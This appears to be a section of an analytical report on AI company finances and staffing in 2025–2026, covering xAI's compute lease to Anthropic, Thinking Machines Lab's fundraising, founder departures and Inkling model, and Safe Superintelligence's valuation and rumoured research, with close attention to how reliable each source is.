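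By then Anthropic had become xAI's customer. Palazzolo and Anissa Gardizy reported in The Information's AI Agenda newsletter that Anthropic would get 300 megawatts of capacity, or more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which was essentially all of xAI's original Colossus data centre in Memphis. They also reported that xAI's servers were less busy than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this was costing SpaceX billions of dollars as it was trying to sell shares. SpaceWar gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

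The newsletter's explanation for the decision to rent is that xAI had built more computing capacity than it could use, its research staff was shrinking, and Anthropic was short of servers. Kay suggested that the history between the two labs also helps explain the decision, but the newsletter's simpler explanation is probably sufficient. At the full rate, the contract brings in $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's entire revenue in 2025.

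### xAI inside a public company

The prospectus also shows that in 2025 SpaceX's satellite internet business, Starlink, and related services made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while its rocket business lost $0.7 billion. The AI segment's loss left the whole company with an operating loss of $2.6 billion. SpaceX planned to raise $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at $135 each. Musk would keep about 82 per cent of the votes, so new shareholders who disliked how he ran xAI could do little except sell their shares.

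By October 2026, SpaceX's quarterly AI revenue had nearly tripled to $7.6 billion and overtaken Starlink's, according to Gerut's (2026) Fortune article *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. That increase must be from the previous quarter, because the segment took in only $3.2 billion in all of 2025. Gerut attributed the growth to computing leases, Grok, reported deals with Anthropic and Google, and the purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the quarter, its contract alone supplied $3.75 billion, or about half. Much of SpaceX's AI revenue therefore comes from renting computing capacity to Grok's competitors.

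An operating profit leaves out most of what a company spends on new data centres that year, so a company can report one while still burning cash. On The Information's daily programme on 5 June, Weinberg described financial models from Goldman Sachs in which SpaceX burns $350 billion through 2030. Goldman was one of the banks selling the shares, so it had little reason to exaggerate the burn. The October results, the latest SpaceX had published by December 2026, cover too short a period to test the forecast.

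## Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence

SpaceX's audited accounts settled many questions about xAI, but Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) are private and have published nothing comparable. Each raised billions of dollars before it had a product, largely on the reputation of a founder who had left OpenAI in 2024. Thinking Machines Lab had Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and SSI had Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist. Reporters were left to write about valuations and staff moves, and most of their potential sources on both subjects had something to gain.

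### Thinking Machines and Meta's offers

Murati started Thinking Machines in February 2025 with a group of former OpenAI colleagues. In June, Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that the company had raised close to $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. According to Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*, Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Investors who lose confidence in her therefore can't easily remove her, though they can refuse to invest more.

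About a year after Murati left OpenAI, Stephanie Palazzolo profiled her in The Information under the headline "The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati". The article opens with Meta's attempt to hire several of her researchers that summer, all of whom initially refused. Murati sent her staff a flattering news story about it on Slack but warned them not to gloat, because the publicity was a distraction and they had not yet built a product. Two people who saw the message described it to Palazzolo, which is decent evidence for what Murati wrote.

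*The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Zuckerberg first tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab. When Murati declined, Meta approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. The newspaper wrote that Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. A Meta spokesman called this description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that the value of any package depended on Meta's share price rising.

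The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because a package of shares has no single value in advance. Someone who assumes a big enough rise in the share price can get to $1.5 billion from a much smaller grant. The reported figure works out to $250 million a year over six years, four times the annual rate of the offer *The New York Times* reported for Matt Deitke.

Tulloch turned Meta down in the summer and joined it in October. The terms he accepted never became public, so his move confirms that Meta wanted him but not the $1.5 billion figure. He left Meta in September 2026, after about 11 months. If his package did run for six years, he probably gave up most of it.

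Luke Metz, another co-founder, changed employers even faster. He left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, then left OpenAI for Meta that August, so he worked for three of the competing companies within eight months.

### Barret Zoph's departure

Metz left Thinking Machines on the same day as Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the company's chief technology officer. On Wednesday 14 January 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI was hiring both men and their colleague Sam Schoenholz. Zoph would report to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph.

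There are several accounts of that day. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* summarises The Information's reconstruction of a staff meeting. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) relays a report from the technology publication Core Memory, Simo's public post, and an internal memo by Simo that Bloomberg obtained. Murati also posted a short statement on X.

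| Account | What happened | Reason for the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | Murati told the meeting that she had fired Zoph. Metz and Schoenholz resigned over Slack before it ended, which surprised her. | Poor performance and talking to competitors |
| Core Memory | Murati told staff that the company had dismissed Zoph. | "Unethical conduct" |
| Murati's post | The company had "parted ways" with Zoph, and Soumith Chintala would replace him. | None given |
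| Simo's post and memo | The hiring had been in the works for several weeks. Zoph told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and she fired him on Wednesday. | None given, but OpenAI did not share the ethical concerns |

The accounts are consistent on the sequence of events. Simo's "several weeks" supports part of The Information's version, because it means OpenAI was arranging the hires well before Murati acted. But people considering a job change normally talk to other employers, and doing so is not evidence that Zoph did anything improper.

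It seems safest to treat the date of Zoph's departure and his destination as established, but the reasons he left as unknown. Nobody has publicly verified the claim about his performance or the claim about his conduct, and the second is so vague that it would be hard to test. Zoph, OpenAI and Thinking Machines gave Kahn and Goldman no comment on the record. Murati had an interest in presenting the loss of a co-founder as her own decision, and Simo in defending a new senior hire.

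Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving the next day, Guy for OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. The researcher also mentioned frustration over the company's unclear product plans, but thought this had recently been resolved. The same person suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage Murati's fundraising. These explanations all come secondhand from one person, and the last is a guess about Simo's motives.

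The Decoder also repeats The Information's report that the week's events had "rattled" some investors, but does not identify them or say what they intended to do.

### A funding report and its revisions

Thinking Machines was trying to raise money at the time. In November 2025 The Information had reported that it wanted up to $5 billion, and a second source put the target valuation at $50 billion or more, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. Those talks broke down and no one invested at the $50 billion valuation, although the figure appeared in many articles about the company over the following months.

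On 3 September 2026, The Information reported a new attempt by Thinking Machines Lab to raise money. The summary of *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* cites one person with knowledge of the fundraising, who said the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. Accel, an existing investor, was in talks to lead the round.

The Information then updated the article to put the amount at $5 billion to $6 billion and say that Nvidia would supply about half (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). TechCrunch had already published the first figure, "at least $1 billion", and Tech Funding News based an analysis on it on 4 September, a day after the update. The first figure was technically correct, but anyone who took it as an estimate was out by a factor of five. The summary that The Information's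 page supplies to search engines kept the old figure under a headline that said "Billions", which probably confused readers without a subscription.

Amir Efrati, one of the reporters, wrote on X that the new details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the round. Dina points out that a backer briefing its investors is not the same as the company making an announcement. Andreessen Horowitz was in a position to know the details, but it would also look good to its investors if a company it had backed in 2025 more than tripled in value.

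In November, Business Insider cited several people familiar with the negotiations in reporting that Thinking Machines was close to raising $5 billion at a $40 billion pre-money valuation, in a round led by Accel. Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an Albanian-language summary of that story, says the round might close soon. Business Insider had more sources than The Information's first report, which relied on one person, and the terms had hardly changed since September. But the round was still open, and the 2025 talks had failed.

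The share of the company that new investors get is the amount they put in divided by the post-money valuation, which is the pre-money valuation plus that amount. For the November terms this is 5 ÷ (40 + 5), or 11.1 per cent. The same sum for each report gives:

| Report | New money | Pre-money valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, June 2025 | About $2 billion | $10 billion | 16.7% |
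| The Information, 3 September 2026, first version | At least $1 billion | At least $40 billion | 2.4% |
| The Information, updated version | $5–6 billion | At least $40 billion | 11.1–13.0% |
| Business Insider, November 2026 | Close to $5 billion | $40 billion | 11.1% |

The percentages are calculated as if each "at least" figure were exact, but they still show how much the September update changed, because selling a ninth of a company is a major round and selling 2.4 per cent is a small top-up.

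If Nvidia supplied half of the $5 billion, it would get about 5.6 per cent of the company, in addition to what it already owns. Nvidia said in a statement earlier in 2026 that it had made "a significant investment" in Thinking Machines and that the startup would deploy at least one gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems. Hardware on that scale costs tens of billions of dollars, so much of Nvidia's money would presumably come back to it as payment for chips. An investor that is also the main supplier can afford to pay more for shares than one that profits only if they rise. The $40 billion valuation is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of what the company is worth than it would be if Accel and other funds were supplying all the money.

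### Tinker and Inkling

In October 2025 Murati's Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, which lets developers fine-tune models, or train existing models further for a particular task. Rumage (2026) explains in *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* that Tinker uses Low-Rank Adaptation. This method leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones, which makes customising a very large model much cheaper. At first Tinker worked only on models that other organisations had built.

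Thinking Machines Lab released the first model of its own on 15 July 2026. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Its "mixture of experts" design sends each piece of text through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so about 41 billion parameters (4 per cent) are active at a time. There is also a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reports that the lab admits Inkling is not the best model available and that it built the model for companies to fine-tune.

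The Inkling models are a stronger test of the valuation than Tinker, which initially relied on other organisations' models. Inkling shows that the lab could train a large model within six months of losing three of its six founders, although those founders may have done some of the early work. The models are weaker evidence that the lab can make money. Customers can run an open-weight model elsewhere, so Thinking Machines has to earn its revenue from those who choose to customise the model on Tinker, and outsiders can't see how many do. According to Realiteti, Business Insider found that about a third of the original team had left by May.

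### Safe Superintelligence and Meta

Sutskever had a much simpler product plan. In June 2024 he founded SSI with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Hetzner (2024) quotes the announcement: "SSI is our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". The company intends to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

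The argument for this plan is that a company without customers has no release deadlines, so it never has to choose between meeting one and running a safety test. The Information's commentary in 2024 was sceptical, and the plan has weaknesses. A company with no revenue depends on the patience of its investors, who can apply commercial pressure of their own. It also doesn't learn how its systems fail in ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic find many faults in their models after releasing them, whereas SSI's first users would get the most powerful system it had built.

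In a June 2025 exclusive, The Information reported that Meta was in talks to hire Gross and Nat Friedman and to buy out part of NFDG, the venture capital fund they ran together. The next day, CNBC reported that Meta had tried to buy SSI earlier in the year and that Sutskever had refused both to sell and to join Meta. CNBC also reported that Meta would get a stake in NFDG.

The exclusive was right about the hiring. Gross left SSI on 29 June, and the next day Zuckerberg's memo put Friedman in charge of products at Meta's new lab. Gross also joined Meta. In early July Sutskever published a message to his staff and investors announcing that he was taking over as chief executive and that Levy would be president. He mentioned rumours that other companies wanted to buy SSI and said he was flattered but meant to see the work through. His remarks are consistent with CNBC's account, though he named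 no bidder.

The deal for the fund is harder to follow because NFDG is a private partnership and does not publish its accounts. NFDG had invested in SSI in 2024, so depending on the terms, Meta may have acquired a small indirect stake in SSI, which had refused to be bought.

### SSI's valuation

SSI said in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion. It did not disclose a valuation, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters it was $5 billion. In February 2025, Bloomberg reported that SSI was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion. The investment firm Greenoaks was to lead the round with $500 million. Fortune (2025), which relayed the story, notes that Bloomberg cited one person familiar with the deal and that SSI had no revenue.

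In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SSI had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Bloomberg's figure of $30 billion was probably the valuation before the new investment, since the two differ by exactly $2 billion. Wikipedia's article *Safe Superintelligence Inc* puts the staff at about 20 that March, which would make the company worth $1.6 billion per employee. Its valuation rose sixfold in seven months, during which it released nothing. The increase must reflect Sutskever's reputation, whatever he showed investors in private, and the general rise in AI company valuations, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

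Nvidia made the next large investment. On 27 July 2026 it announced that it had invested in SSI and would supply enough Vera Rubin systems to increase SSI's computing power tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). The announcement gives neither the amount nor a valuation. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts the reported sum at $5 billion, and a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), attributes that figure to Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*.

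It is unclear how much SSI has raised in total. The Chinese article, citing the data company PitchBook, gives a figure of $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, but the 2024 and 2025 rounds add up to only $3 billion. Either SSI raised another $4 billion with very little publicity, or PitchBook's total includes money that should be counted elsewhere.

### What is known of SSI's research

Almost nothing about SSI's research is public. Nvidia says it invested after getting "rare access" to the work, and quotes Sutskever as saying SSI has research "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia's engineers are well qualified to judge that research, but Nvidia was also selling hardware to SSI, and the announcement does not describe a method or a result.

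Other outlets have relied on rumours. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), from late August, reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, expected the company's first language model by early the following week. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), a forecasting page that gives its date as 14 November, finds that SSI had still released no model, product or paper, so Baker was apparently wrong.

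Globes also reported a theory from unnamed experts that SSI has built a model that changes its own parameters as it reads, so it would go on learning after release. An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed after training. If a user gives it a document, the model can refer to the text during that conversation but keeps nothing afterwards. The only first-hand account comes from a researcher in Toronto who described on X a model from an anonymous company. The researcher did not name SSI, so the connection to the company is a guess.

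The same experts thought that such a model should be safer, but that does not obviously follow. Tests before release are informative because people then use the same model that the developers tested. If the parameters keep changing, a model could pass every test one month and behave differently the next, so SSI would need a way to check it continuously. No outlet, including The Information, has been able to report whether SSI has one.
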